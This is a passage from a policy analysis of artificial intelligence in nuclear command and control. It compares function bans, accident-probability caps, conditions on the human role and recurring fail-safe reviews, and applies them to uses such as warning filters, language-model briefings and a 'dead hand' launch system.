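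Outside specialists disagree about how fast the three states are adopting AI for nuclear uses. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, thought it likely that all three would explore such uses in search of an advantage. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes their militaries as "racing to integrate AI tools" into conventional forces and nuclear command. Scharre and Depp see nuclear AI as a low priority at the Pentagon. The public evidence of a race is much stronger for conventional forces than for nuclear command. But a foreign planner who reads that the Pentagon wants a "decision advantage" cannot be sure that nuclear command is an exception.

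### One standard or several?

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. The idea that circumstances matter has some merit, since a state with a small arsenal and six minutes of warning can't wait as comfortably as one with submarines hidden at sea.

These differences explain why a state might want a machine to launch its weapons, but they give its neighbours no reason to accept the risk. A short warning time also leaves less time to notice a machine's mistake, so an exemption would go to the states least able to correct such mistakes. Almost any state could also claim the exemption. Lowther and McGiffin argued for an American dead hand partly on the ground that some missiles might leave only six minutes, although the United States has 14 missile submarines.

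Different requirements for different countries make more sense for uses that stop short of a launch. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) holds that the risk depends on the role of humans, whether AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The same warning software might be one check among several in the United States but a single point of failure in a country with one radar network. A common rule against relying on any single system would then demand more of the second country, which would need another source of warning before it could safely use the software.

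A state's nuclear doctrine is a weaker reason to judge its use of AI leniently. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first should make a state more willing to wait, and so less in need of fast automation. But a government can drop that promise in a day, and rivals who doubt it will judge the software by what it could do.

### What could make a promise believable

A promise to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons is hard to verify. States are very unlikely to show rivals their source code, because a rival might find a weakness in it. That fear is reasonable, since in war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. Even full access to the code would not prove that the same code was running the next day. A state could also keep the promise in name only,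 by ordering an officer at the console to approve whatever the machine recommended.

Rivals can compare a state's behaviour with its published doctrine. India has announced that only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies information for the decision. If Indian exercises regularly left out the political council, foreign intelligence services might notice. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that states also ban automated launch in domestic law. A violation would then have more serious consequences, and more officials would have to keep it secret.

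Officers from rival states could go further and explain to each other, step by step, who has to act between a warning and a launch. This would expose differences in what they mean by keeping humans in the loop. Saltini found that experts from all five states endorsed that principle, but it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. The project also ran two tabletop exercises about crises in which one side believed that the other had added AI to its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Governments could run such exercises themselves.

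It would help if states notified each other of changes and accidents. A state could warn its rivals before replacing its early-warning software, so that odd behaviour during the switch did not look like preparation for war. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues propose similar lines for AI, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. They also point to the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how ships and aircraft behave near each other. Comparable rules could keep underwater drones away from missile submarines, and navies could observe at least some violations.

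Inspectors can also check where warheads are stored, as well as checking code. No software can launch a warhead that is in a storehouse several kilometres from its missile. The United States and Russia would have to give up prompt launch to store warheads this way. India seems to be moving away from separate storage, with sealed missile canisters that allow crews to fit warheads in advance.

A less drastic option is to let visitors confirm that a launch circuit has a physical switch which only a person can close. One visit would prove little. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has hidden an automatic bypass in one of ten command posts, and inspectors who would recognise it visit three posts at random. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to

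(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15 per cent.

After five such visits, each to a fresh random choice of posts, it would be about 4 per cent.

Sceptics can answer that a state would put the bypass elsewhere, or leave it off until it was needed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to be activated in a crisis, so a peacetime visitor might have found nothing running. Political conditions are also poor. Kimball wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits, but complains that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons. An auditor whom one government trusted with its secrets would probably not reassure another government.

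Schwartz and Horowitz concede that a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify, but still favour one because breaking a public commitment would harm the state that broke it. Their own theory provides a better reason. A leader who automated launch to frighten others would have to tell them, and would thereby reveal the violation. Even if the leader were bluffing, the claim would publicly break the commitment.

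This logic would not apply to a secret system that existed only to reassure its owner's leaders, just as it did not apply to Perimeter. The surest way to discourage a rival from building such a system is to leave it confident that it could retaliate without one. That would mean refraining from hunting the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, but few militaries would want to promise this, and the promise would be about as hard to verify.

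## Rules proposed for drawing the line

A promise of human control doesn't tell an engineer what to build. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn this "broad political principle into operational safeguards". Specialists have proposed four kinds of rule that might do this:

- *Function bans* forbid AI in named jobs, such as ordering a launch or choosing targets.
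- *A probability cap* sets a maximum chance of an accidental launch and leaves each state to decide how to stay below it.
- *Conditions on the human role* require, for example, independent evidence and a minimum time to decide.
- *Fail-safe reviews* have an independent team examine a state's whole nuclear system at regular intervals.

Rivals can't easily check each other's software, so each state would mostly have to enforce these rules on itself.

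### Forbidding AI in named functions

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued in detail for function bans in a July 2026 speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates. Under his proposal, early-warning AI would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. AI would not select targets, either for war plans or for further strikes once a nuclear war had begun. Command systems would also contain automatic "firebreaks" that stop any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it.

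Bans are attractive because they are clear. An inspector with access can usually tell whether software can send a launch order, without estimating how often it makes mistakes. Governments are also close to agreeing on the most important ban. According to Kimball, the United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, which removes much of the doubt about whether the Trump administration accepts it. Russia said in its May report that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in nuclear weapons, the closest it is known to have come to such a promise.

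AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine. On this view, AI makes nuclear war more likely by fuelling arms races, causing miscalculation and speeding up events, and a ban on AI launch decisions prevents none of this. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand shows that the ban has some purpose, and the ban has few drawbacks. But it leaves nearly all the disputed uses unrestricted.

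Extending a launch ban to targeting would cover more uses of AI, but the line would be harder to draw. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June 2026 to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee that approved a launch ban the same month left targeting out, the Arms Control Association reports. Suppose image-recognition software marks 300 buildings as possible missile garages, and a planner puts 40 of them into a war plan. The planner chose the targets, but only from buildings the software had marked. A strict ban on AI in targeting would rule out this software and much ordinary intelligence work, while a lenient one would allow software to make most of the selection.

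A ban that mentioned only AI would not cover a dead hand built from fixed rules and seismic sensors. The Senate draft avoids this gap by also covering autonomy. Su and colleagues, who propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, point out that it might have to cover every craft able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear drone was conventional. The ban would then be harder to evade, but states would find it much harder to accept because militaries want autonomous aircraft for conventional war. Su and colleagues think reasons like this make blanket bans on capabilities unlikely.

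The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) reviews other people's proposals and does not state the institute's own policy. The options it lists include banning fully autonomous systems and automated retaliation while strictly regulating early warning and decision support.

### Capping the probability of an accidental launch

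Saltini and Pan would regulate the outcome instead of the software. American regulators once told reactor designers which safety features to include, but new kinds of reactor made many of those features irrelevant, so the regulators increasingly set results for designers to achieve. They illustrated this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. AI changes faster than reactors do, and nuclear states will use it in different ways, so a shared requirement for results may suit them better than a shared list of forbidden designs.

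Militaries have used this method on nuclear weapons themselves. An older U.S. Air Force instruction set numerical limits on the probability of inadvertently launching, releasing or arming a weapon. A 1996 U.S. Department of Defense manual describes separate analyses of unauthorised and inadvertent launches. But these documents deal with weapons and the equipment that controls them. Saltini and Pan would extend the method to warning software and to the people who read its output, whose failure rates are much harder to measure.

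A cap can also sound stricter than it is. If nine states each ran a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years would be

1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰ = 4.4 per cent,

because nine states over 50 years make 450 chances for an accident. The table compares this with two stricter caps, including the 1 in 10 million that Saltini and Pan give as an example.

| Cap for each state, per year | Chance of an accident among nine states in 50 years | Failure-free years needed to show it by testing alone |
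|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.045% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0045% | 30 million |

The last column uses a 95 per cent confidence level. Even nine identical systems running side by side would need about 3,300 years to show that they meet the loosest cap. The nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without a known accidental launch. At the same confidence level, that record shows only that the average risk was below about 1 in 170 per year, and it doesn't cover any new software a state installs.

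Engineers can better estimate the risk of a rare accident with fault analysis, which breaks the accident into failures common enough to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software reports a false attack once a year, and that this causes an accidental launch only if two safeguards both miss the error. If each safeguard misses one false report in 100, and they fail independently, the risk of an accidental launch is 1 in 10,000 per year. About 300 trials without a miss would support the figure for each safeguard, so 600 trials could replace 30,000 years of observation without an accidental launch. The analysis would also show which safeguard most needed improving.

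This reasoning depends on the two safeguards failing independently, because a shared flaw could defeat both at once. To show by testing that both miss the same false report no more than once in 10,000 times, engineers would have to test both on the same 30,000 false reports without a double failure. Two programs might finish those trials in a day, but a crew handling ten simulated reports a day would need more than eight years, and its members would know they were in a simulator.

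Fault analysis also leaves out any accident that nobody has imagined, and it is poorly suited to an enemy, who will look for the weakest safeguard rather than strike at random. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole system in a real crisis. Even for older technology, Hayes finds that the overall probability of successfully carrying out a genuine order is unknown, although the United States regularly tests its NC3, including simulated launches of silo missiles twice a year.

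Saltini and Pan think that trying to quantify the risk would be worthwhile even if it failed, because the attempt would show how little a promise of human control alone guarantees. They also suggest a more modest goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. This is easier to defend than a fixed cap because engineers could run the old and new systems on the same data and compare their mistakes without knowing the absolute risk of either. The comparison would reveal if the new system was plainly worse, though it would miss very rare faults.

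### Setting conditions on the human role

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would permit a fully automated warning chain, as long as a person made the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses this example to argue for meaningful human control, the first of its five principles. A rule based on that principle would set conditions that the automated chain fails to meet, such as requiring evidence from outside the chain.

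The Future of Life Institute lists two conditions: no launch decision should rest on a single source, and "human intelligence" must verify it. The second could mean that a person has to think about the evidence, which is easy to satisfy, or that spies have to confirm the attack, which would usually be impossible within half an hour.

"Single source" also needs a definition. A workable rule would count two kinds of sensor as separate sources only if each had its own software and a person could see both results. The institute's list of research topics includes backup algorithms trained on different data. These would help, although two sets of simulated attacks used as training data could still rest on the same assumptions about how a war would start.

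A minimum decision time is simpler to define but harder to accept. Suppose a leader must have at least ten minutes to decide after a second kind of sensor confirms an attack. On Blair's timeline, radars detect the incoming missiles between minutes 10 and 15, and the president has to choose by about minute 20 to save the U.S. silo missiles. The United States could launch on warning only if the radars confirmed the attack close to minute 10. India and Pakistan could not launch on warning at all, because the flight time between their capitals is about seven minutes.

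So a rule about time is partly a rule about launch on warning. Kimball would welcome that, since his speech also asks states to move away from prompt retaliation. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground would see the rule as a form of disarmament. That objection is serious, but the rule could apply only to launches before any warhead has landed, so that it would not delay retaliation after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also includes the relevant principle that nobody should judge AI in nuclear command without considering the state's forces and doctrine.

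The article argues that international limits on AI are very unlikely because states could not verify them. It therefore suggests that each state restrain itself by screening its own uses of AI against six signs of lower risk. It also says AI could help strengthen human control, for example by checking the identity of people who handle nuclear weapons.

The article disagrees with Saltini and Pan about using a single score. According to the article, the six signs have no common scale, so policymakers have to weigh them together. Saltini and Pan could reply that without a number, nobody can say when the safeguards are good enough. Their case is stronger for warning filters, because engineers can count the filters' mistakes, but the article is more convincing on advice to leaders, where there is no correct answer to count errors against.

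### Requiring recurring independent reviews

"Fail-safe" is an engineering term for a system that does no great harm when part of it breaks. By 1958 the US Air Force was using the term for bombers that could take off during an alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025).

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have comprehensively reviewed its safeguards, and it has done so twice. An independent commission carried out the first review from 1990 to 1992, examining whether the system could prevent unauthorised use and carry out a genuine order reliably and on time. At least one change followed, when the US Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second review in a defence law for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space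 and information warfare.

The results of the second review are secret. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that it had not. NTI is more likely to be right because it worked with Congress to set up the review. Neither source shows whether the government has acted on the findings.

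The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular reviews that cover AI. Its senior director Isabelle Williams argues that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that AI undermines, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models. NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) therefore recommends that reviewers consult scientists and private companies and be free to propose changes to policy as well as equipment.

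A review has two advantages over the other rules. A state can conduct one without negotiating with anyone, and reviewers can follow information wherever it goes, including from a chatbot in an ordinary intelligence office to a president's briefing, whereas a ban or a cap covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw.

Reviewers need a standard to judge against. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) is mandatory for organisations that design or modify weapon software, but participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for AI in the wider NC3 system. Two equally careful teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same briefing tool.

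A government can also ignore a review, especially a secret one. The Senate's draft law would make that a little harder by creating a central record of system failures and near misses for later reviewers to use. It would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that AI systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Kimball also proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials.

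Timing is another weakness. About thirty years passed between the two American reviews, but a developer may replace a commercial model after a few months. A review every five years would mostly cover software that was about to be replaced. A better rule would require a short review before each major change and a full one every few years.

Other states already have parts of this. French law separates the people who secure the weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them, and the government reports on these controls to parliament. Britain has a group that appears to monitor and audit weaknesses in its nuclear forces, but has published very little about it. Berghofer suggests that both countries should describe their safeguards in papers for the NPT. Su and colleagues ask that any future review also examine how AI models fail and how enemies might attack them.

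### Five uses under the four rules

The verdicts below assume a fairly demanding version of each rule. The function ban is Kimball's, and the cap is 1 in 10 million per year. The conditions are two independent sources, time to question them and a real ability to decide otherwise. The review has the same two-sided task as the 1990 American review. All the verdicts are inferences, and those in the last column are predictions of what sensible reviewers would recommend.

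| Use | Function ban | Probability cap | Conditions on the human role | Fail-safe review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter removes false tracks before an operator sees them | Permitted | Permitted, probably encouraged | Forbidden unless operators can see what it removed | Probably permitted if it flags tracks instead of removing them |
| A language model briefs the leader | Permitted | Unclear, since nobody can estimate the risk | Permitted if people who have read the reports also brief the leader | Depends on the model, with a new check after each update |
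| A tool ranks strike options | Forbidden if it selects targets | Mostly not covered | Permitted in peacetime planning, forbidden with minutes left | Probably limited to planning |
| A system can block a suspect order | Permitted | Permitted, probably encouraged | Forbidden unless a person can lift the block | Probably permitted with an override |
| A dead hand launches if the leaders are killed | Forbidden | Permitted if its estimated risk is low enough | Forbidden | Almost certainly rejected, but only as advice |

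The rules come closest to agreeing on the filter. All four would probably permit it if it left doubtful tracks on the screen with a warning label. They disagree about the version that deletes tracks because the cap counts only mistaken launches. If the filter deleted a real missile track, a country might lose its chance to respond, but the deletion would not cause an accidental launch, so the filter would count as an improvement under the cap.

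The same gap is clearer with the order-blocking system. Suppose it blocks 99 per cent of mistaken orders but also 5 per cent of genuine ones. The risk of an accidental launch falls a hundredfold, which makes the cap much easier to meet. But the cap does not cover the genuine orders the system blocks, and an enemy who learned how to trigger it could block many more. Reviewers with a duty to consider both kinds of failure would notice this. A second cap, on the chance that a genuine order fails, would also address the problem, but a state would then have to decide how many failed genuine orders it would accept to prevent one mistaken launch.

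Fault analysis is hard to apply to the language model because it would need a figure for how often a fluent briefing would persuade a leader to act when they would otherwise have waited, and no experiment has produced one. A human-role condition ensures that the leader also hears from people who have read the original reports, which does not require that figure. This is less precise than a cap, but a government could put it into practice immediately.

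The rules treat the ranking tool differently because its worst result might not be an accident. A leader could receive accurate warning of a real but limited attack, follow a bad recommendation and deliberately order a disastrous strike. This would not count as a malfunction under the cap. Kimball's ban would prevent it if the tool chose targets, but perhaps not if the tool only ranked options that human planners had written. The ban would also stop planners from using the tool in peacetime, when they have weeks to find its mistakes. The human-role conditions fit this use better because they distinguish between a planner who has a month to review a recommendation and a president who has seven minutes.

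Three of the rules would forbid a dead hand, but the cap might allow one. Defenders of a dead hand could calculate a tiny risk by using hypothetical attacks and assuming that failures are independent, and no amount of practical testing would prove them wrong in time. Saltini and Pan would keep human control alongside their cap. A government that adopts several rules should likewise let the ban on machine launches override a favourable risk estimate, and should allow a review to tighten the ban but never to waive it. Otherwise a committee, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, could approve a dead hand because it believed an estimate that nobody could check.
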